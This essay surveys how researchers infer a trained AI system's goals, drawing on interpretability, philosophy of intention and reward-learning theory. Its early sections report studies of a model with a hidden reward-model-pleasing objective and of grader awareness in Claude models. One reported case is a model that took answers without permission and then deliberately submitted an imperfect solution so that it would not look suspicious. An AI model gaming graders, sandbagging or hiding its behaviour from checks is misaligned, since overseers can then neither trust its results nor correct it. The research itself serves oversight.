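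Marks and colleagues had got around their own model's defences by having it complete text other than an assistant's answers. When it continued a description of an assistant's strange behaviour, it revealed something about reward models in 11.4% of samples. The same method almost never worked on the new version.

Sheshadri and colleagues got more promising results by examining the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks them down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature became active when the model added needless decimals, recommended a film, told people to vote or gave a country's population in brackets. On the surface these behaviours have nothing in common, but the same feature was also active on the documents that described the errors, which suggests that the model had connected the behaviours to a single idea.

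But in the original Llama model, the feature mostly responded to technical subjects, including chemistry and machine learning, so the label "what reward models like" would be hard to justify. The researchers observed when the feature was active but did not change it to see whether the behaviour stopped. They also did not ask any team to find the hidden aim, so they don't know whether the feature would have led anyone to it.

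### Signs that models have the grader in mind

Developers now look for thoughts about graders in models that nobody has deliberately trained to cheat. Højmark and colleagues collect several findings from the system cards, or safety reports, for Anthropic's Claude models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

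The strongest evidence concerns Claude Fable 5. Probes could detect from its activations whether a training task was easy to exploit, and this distinction became clearer over training. When researchers steered the activations away from the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the model was using that representation. This doesn't show that its goal was approval, because information about how work will be checked can also help a model whose goal is to do the task properly interpret an unclear request.

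Awareness of graders also differs from awareness of tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of an evaluation appeared more often in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but researchers can't assume this.

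Contrastive training on documents avoids part of this problem, because the prompt contains no conflict for the model to notice. The method would fail if models began to doubt the documents. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 transcripts for such doubts, though they could find only those a model had put into words. They found one case, in which one of the cheating models wrote that its information about the grader might be a red herring but still used the quotation marks the grader preferred.

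## Whether there is a fact about what a trained system's goal is

When researchers move a coin, edit an activation or change what a model believes about its grader, they seem to assume that the system has some goal for them to find. Daniel Dennett's work suggests another way to think about goals. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour we can sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them, a strategy Dennett calls the intentional stance. To take this stance towards the parcel robot, we work out what it ought to believe given what its camera has recorded, suppose that it wants parcels on the mat, and predict that it will do whatever would be rational for an agent with those beliefs and that desire. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system we can predict and explain in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

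On this view, having a goal means that an observer who attributes that goal to the system can predict its behavior well. Some attributions are still wrong. If we suppose that the robot wants to reach the far wall, our predictions will fail at the first delivery. But when two attributions predict equally well, the stance gives us no reason to call one of them the true one. "It wants parcels on the mat" and "it wants a 'yes' from the program" predict equally well until someone lays down a photograph, although one of them might still be correct under a theory of content that appeals to a system's history.

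### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of explanation:

1. The observer considers many possible devices, which are rules that turn inputs directly into outputs. Each rule makes the recorded outputs more or less probable, and the weighted average of these probabilities is M_d.
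2. The observer considers many possible goals and works out the best actions for each. An agent with a given goal takes one of its best actions, apart from some share of random errors. The weighted average over goals is M_g.
3. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as M_g/(M_g + M_d).

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. The possible devices could respond only to the square in front of them and their own last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. Each possible agent wanted one of the balloons.

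| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route was better evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach by the clumsy route without aiming for it. A short, direct route is also fairly easy to describe as a set of reactions.

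The result depends on what the observer is willing to consider. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for a different one. An observer who allowed for changes of goal would conclude that it was an agent, while one who didn't would conclude that it was a device. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. The result also depends on how much computing the observer can do. The network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, so most of us will find it much easier to say that it wants to win.

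One critic points out that the experiments work because the researchers chose four sensible goals by hand. If any reward function counts as a goal, some goal always rewards exactly the moves the triangle made. Orseau and colleagues discourage such explanations by giving complicated goals less weight. In one version, a goal that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 2⁻²⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰, so that not everything looks like an agent. The critic finds this ad hoc.

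The same critic objects that the method treats mistakes as random. An average chess player who faces a grandmaster is trying to win, and loses because of what they overlook. Someone taking Dennett's stance can predict those mistakes from the player's false beliefs. Treating mistakes as random seems a serious limitation for trained networks, whose errors are often systematic.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

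Even if everyone agrees that the robot is an agent, its behaviour fits infinitely many reward functions. Let R be the reward for moving from state s to state s′, and let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that the best policy stays the same if we replace R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called reward shaping. Over a whole run, the robot gains Φ for each state as it arrives and loses it again as it leaves, so everything cancels except the first term:

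[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

(If the run ends, Φ has to be 0 in the final state.) The robot can't change where it starts, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount.

Suppose again that in state A the robot holds a parcel on the far side of the bay, and in state B it holds one beside the mat. Delivery ends the run, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 5 in state B and 0 everywhere else.

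| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| Waiting at B | 0 | −0.5 |
| B back to A | 0 | −5 |
| B to delivery | 1 | −4 |

With the shaped rewards, a delivery from A is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, the same as before. Waiting beside the mat forever and going back and forth are each still worth 0. Someone who saw only the shaped rewards might think the robot's goal was to approach the mat and avoid making deliveries.

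The penalty for going back is essential because if the engineers added only the 4.5 for approaching the mat, going back and forth would be worth about 23.7 and a delivery only 5.4. Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, the only other kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward function. Imperfect behaviour can reveal more than perfect behaviour. If an agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the frequency of its mistakes shows how much better one action is than another. Even then, the data can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by reward shaping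 or by a redistribution of reward among the possible results of an action.

Suppose that when a warehouse robot pushes a parcel, it lands on the mat 90% of the time and on the floor 10% of the time, and that the run ends either way. A reward of 1 for the mat and 0 for the floor averages 0.9 per push, and so does a reward of 0 for the mat and 9 for the floor. Under these conditions, we can't tell from any record of the robot's choices which result it is after. But if someone polishes the loading bay and half the parcels end up on the floor, a push averages 0.5 under the first scheme and 4.5 under the second, so the two schemes could lead to different choices.

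Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an action's results have different probabilities in a new environment, a reward function inferred in the old one could imply any average reward for that action. The ambiguity is harmless for someone who only wants the best policy for the original warehouse. Data from several environments can reduce it, so researchers who want to find out what a system is pursuing have good reason to change its surroundings.

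### What reward numbers mean

Some of this ambiguity may be only a matter of notation. Abel and Ho compare rewards to the syntax of a language. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning. Rewards get their meaning from the preferences among policies that they express, given a rule for adding them up over time and averaging over chance, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The two columns of rewards in the last table express the same preferences, so on this view they are one goal written in two ways.

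The form of the rewards can still affect the behavior of a robot that plans badly. A robot that looked only one step ahead and used the shaped rewards would go to B and stay there, because waiting reduces its reward by 0.5 and delivering reduces it by 4. Engineers who found these numbers inside the robot would learn something useful about how it might fail.

Abel and Ho's view also leaves the original question open in an ordinary warehouse. If no photograph can ever appear there, wanting parcels and wanting a "yes" produce the same ranking of policies. Bowling and colleagues treat policies as interchangeable when they lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. By that standard, a preference couldn't be about the difference between two robots that would act differently only in a situation that never arises.

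A reward that depends only on the latest step can't express the earlier rule about passing two pallets on the same side, because the total reward for the two consistent trips equals the total for the two mixed trips. The same is true whenever the robot has to do the same thing in two states and its actions there don't affect what comes next, even if it visits one state more often.

Rewards can express a slightly different preference. Suppose the agent visits each of the two states once, choosing action a or b in each, and only choosing b in both (bb) is unacceptable. A reward of 1 for a and 0 for b gives totals of 2 for aa, 1 for ab and ba, and 0 for bb, so all three acceptable policies beat the unacceptable one. But no rewards make exactly those three optimal, because if aa, ab and ba were equally good, bb would be too.

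*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves the general theorem that some finite environments have a preference no reward can express. Abel and Ho's summary reads as if all of them did, but in an environment with a single decision, we can always give 1 to the acceptable actions and 0 to the rest. Still, inexpressible preferences aren't rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. Such sets were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike.

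*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that if several policies are optimal for some reward, any mixture of their actions must also be optimal. Suppose a robot passes through two states on each run and always takes the same action in both, choosing a on half its runs and b on the other half. An observer who tries to infer the robot's goal from this behaviour, considering only rewards for single steps, will see an even split in each state and conclude that the robot is indifferent between a and b. The observer will then expect it to mix the two actions on half its runs, which it never does. The observer's method cannot express the robot's rule of taking the same action in both states.

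### Objections to measuring goals

Researchers have nevertheless tried to measure how far a system pursues a goal. Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming it maximises a given utility function. Tom Everitt and colleagues first measure what a language model can do, then its tendency to use those abilities on a task. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's group found that this tendency is distinct from performance and carries over between tasks.

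Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. In their view, a score tells us how well a formal model fits a system, and nothing about a property that the system has by itself. Several of their arguments concern a mouse that may or may not want cheese:

- In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese may look just like one that wanders at random. The same happens if a black hole replaces the cheese and pulls the mouse in whatever it does.
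- The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, an end to its hunger, or cheese now but not tomorrow. We can always add another detail to the description of its goal.
- If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

The first argument shows only that some mazes are bad tests. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is already zero when a system can't affect the outcome, and Everitt and colleagues' approach would help separate lack of ability from lack of interest. The argument about two mice shows that a goal can be hard to calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves warn against treating the absence of a measurement as evidence of absence. Their point about detail is harder to answer, since no finite set of tests can check every detail we might add.

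They also have doubts about looking for goals inside a system. Different systems might pursue cheese by different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A system's surroundings can also help determine what its goal is. A mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only that it is searching for something yellow. They cite research in which the brains of mice seemed to represent progress through a task rather than the goal itself.

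Their own experiment is less persuasive. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, then trained a second classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This second classifier did no better than chance. But if two networks classify inputs differently, their weights must differ, and running the networks would reveal the difference. The experiment shows that raw weights are hard to read, but it doesn't test probes that use activations, which have located targets and planned moves in game-playing networks.

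*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a newer test that takes its definition of intentionality partly from American case law. It scores whether an AI system keeps to a stable goal when its instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it, and whether its actions remain consistent over a conversation. The test may be useful for managing risk, and regulators could use its scores as thresholds. But it measures how firmly a system holds a goal rather than what the goal is about, so a robot whose goal is parcels could get the same score as one whose goal is a "yes".

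### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention that distinguishes intended outcomes from side effects. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

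The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee may intend to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off, because it would skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed anyway. Some actions have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, as when Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save on tax. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make another action as good.

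Suppose reaching its goal is worth 1 to the parcel robot and the effort of a delivery subtracts 0.1, so delivering is worth 0.9 and staying put is worth 0. The engineers then rig the program to output "yes" whatever the robot does. If the robot's goal is a "yes", staying put is now worth 1, and it should stop working. If its goal is parcels on the mat, the values haven't changed, and it should carry on delivering.

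This definition refers to the agent's own beliefs and utilities, which we usually can't observe. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that depends only on whether the agent changes its behaviour when we guarantee the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent adapts optimally to every change and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. Under the second version, the CoinRun agent didn't intend to get the coin, because it kept running to the end of the level when the coin was right in front of it.

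They also tested GPT-4, an older language model. A user who thought they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin if the user wasn't allergic. The goal of its first answer was apparently to get help to the user.

In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence made it notice the danger. We usually have to tell a language model something to guarantee an outcome for it, and this can change its other beliefs.

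### What internal evidence can settle

Someone who thinks goals are real states of a system can accept that behaviour leaves many possibilities open. Two robots could respond to every series of images in the same way, even though one plans its routes with a map of the warehouse and the other looks up each movement in an enormous table. On Dennett's view, they have the same goals. But if the engineers moved the mat on the first robot's map, the robot would find its own way to the new location, whereas changing one entry in the second robot's table would change only one movement. Experiments that redirect networks by editing their activations rely on the same difference, and they rule out explanations that behaviour alone would permit.

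A supporter of Dennett could reply that these experiments just give us more behaviour to predict, including how the system behaves after an edit. That seems right, and once both sides count edits as evidence, in practice they should usually prefer the same description of the robot.

Such evidence is still imprecise in language models. Arghal and colleagues decoded a map from GPT-OSS-20B's activations as it navigated grids, and many of its wrong moves were right according to that map. But averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of its moves were right in the real grid and only 82.5% were right according to the decoded map. The researchers think the map fits the moves less well because they reduced it to one position for the goal and one for the agent. The fit improved when they allowed several positions, though this also makes it easier for any move to count as right. Still, the model did about equally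 well when they rotated or reflected the grids, so it wasn't relying on a few familiar layouts.

Philosophers who ground beliefs and desires in interpretation can narrow the possibilities in another way. Williams notes that raising all of someone's utilities by the same amount, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change what they should choose. So we can't tell from someone's choices alone whether they are picking the best of several good options or the least bad of several bad ones. Williams suggests that the correct interpretation makes a person as reasonable as possible, given their evidence, and so would not attribute to them an ultimate desire for a saucer of mud.

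This principle is risky for trained systems, though it may work for people. Wanting parcels on a mat makes more sense to us than wanting a program to output "yes", so the principle would lead us to attribute the goal the engineers intended. But training can produce goals that no reasonable person would have, and these are the ones engineers most need to find.

Some questions about a system's goal may have no answer, however much we know about its internals. Suppose full and empty boxes look and move alike, and nothing in the parcel robot's network responds to the difference. Then the robot has no preference for full boxes that a better experiment could reveal. If it rejects photographs, its goal is definite enough to exclude them, but it doesn't specify what must be in the box. If the engineers need the robot to reject empty boxes, they will have to give it a way to detect them and train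 it again. That would give the robot a more precise goal, but it wouldn't show what its earlier goal was.
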